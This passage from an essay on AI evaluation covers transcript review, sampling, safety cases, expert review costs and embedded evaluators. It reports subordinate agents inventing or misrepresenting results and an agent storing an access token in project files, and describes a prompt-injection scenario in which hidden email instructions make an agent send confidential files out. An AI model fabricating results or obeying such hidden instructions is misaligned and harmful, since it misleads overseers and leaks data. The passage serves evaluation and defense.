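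The logs also contained evidence about safety that a grade for the paper's quality would not have included. The researchers found no attempt to deceive the reviewers with false results, but they found five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five. In one run, an agent saved an access token, which works like a password, among the project's files.

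Readers can make such a review systematic by deciding on their questions first and drawing a random sample of transcripts. Two people read each transcript separately, record the passages that support their answers, and compare notes. If 5% of a large set of transcripts contain a certain fault, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 1,000 contains it, the chance is about 6%. For rare faults, readers need an automatic search that flags suspicious transcripts. They should also read some unflagged transcripts to find out what the search misses.

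Kirgis and colleagues warn that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than ones they didn't expect. Publishing the transcripts lets critics look for others, but the team withheld the detailed logs of one agent because the original paper was not yet public. A company may also withhold transcripts that contain private data or dangerous instructions.

### A score as one part of a safety case

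A safety case sets out the whole argument for a decision, so a score, an inspection and an expert's opinion can each have a defined role in it. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to sort its email. The main risk is that an attacker hides instructions in a message that make the agent send confidential files to an outsider.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent rarely obeys hidden instructions | No failures in 1,000 tests |
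| An agent that obeys them cannot send files outside the company | Engineers inspect its permissions and try to get around them |
| The tests resemble real attacks | Security experts compare them with recent incidents and write new ones |
| Staff would notice a leak in time to limit the damage | The company runs a surprise exercise |

The test score supports only the first claim, by putting an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. Even that bound depends on the third claim. If security experts find a common kind of attack that the tests left out, the company knows which part of the argument has failed and can fix it before release.

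Safety cases can understate risk by multiplying the failure rates of two protections, because an attacker who understands the system may look for a message that defeats both at once. If the agent obeys 0.3% of attacks and the permissions fail to stop 1% of those, multiplying gives a success rate of three attacks in 100,000, but such an attacker could succeed more often.

A safety case can also make a weak decision look well supported, because the developer usually writes it, knows which conclusion it wants, and can choose evidence that supports each claim. A separate team should therefore try to refute the safety case, and the developer should publish any objections that remain unresolved.

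### Time, comparison and the shortage of experts

Expert review is slow. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each required specialists and days of reviewing, whereas a developer can run many benchmarks every night. But experts don't have to review everything, and a benchmark can help select what they read. If a test produces 1,000 transcripts and each takes 20 minutes to read, reading them all takes 333 hours. Reading 50 that the benchmark flags and 50 chosen at random from the rest takes 33 hours.

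Expert judgements are also harder to compare than benchmark scores, because one reviewer may be stricter than another. Evaluators can partly correct for this by giving the same reviewers unlabelled work from several models, mixed with human work as a reference. METR did this when it asked maintainers to review code. Comparing results from different years is harder, because the reviewers and their standards may have changed. A fixed benchmark is better for comparisons over time until models saturate it or learn its answers.

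The shortage of qualified judges has no easy solution, but it affects benchmarks too. Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a question separates leading models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. As models improve, only a small group of experts can write such questions, and the cost of each new one rises faster and faster. In data on over 1,000 professionals from the platform micro1, they find a premium for evaluation work that requires a high level of judgement.

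Esposito and Zhang's model also predicts that private benchmark makers will spend too little on validity. Suppose an expert audit costs $10,000 and is worth a total of $20,000 to the benchmark's users. If the maker receives only 30% of that value, or $6,000, it will not pay for the audit. They recommend public or partly public funding, with secret questions and open procedures. Such funding could also pay for expert reviews, which likewise mostly benefit people who do not pay for them.

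### Who should do the judging

A developer's own staff usually know a model best, but their employer gains from its release. Outside evaluators are more independent but often see too little. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the company as a compromise. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

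Embedded evaluators could read internal transcripts and question the researchers who trained a model, which would help with problems that ordinary tests cannot settle. Their independence would depend on the terms of their engagement. A developer that chooses the evaluators, pays them and approves their reports can avoid criticism without asking anyone to change a conclusion, because it can hire someone more agreeable next time. Evaluators who spend months in a company may also come to share its assumptions. Zvijac wanted to separate assessors from planners to avoid this danger.

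Letting another body choose and pay the evaluators would reduce this pressure. The evaluators would also need the right to publish their conclusions and state what evidence the company withheld. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people with different views do these evaluations, and they invite critics to work with them on later studies. A company could include one evaluator who expects its model to be dangerous and one who doesn't, and before the tests have both write down what result would change their minds.
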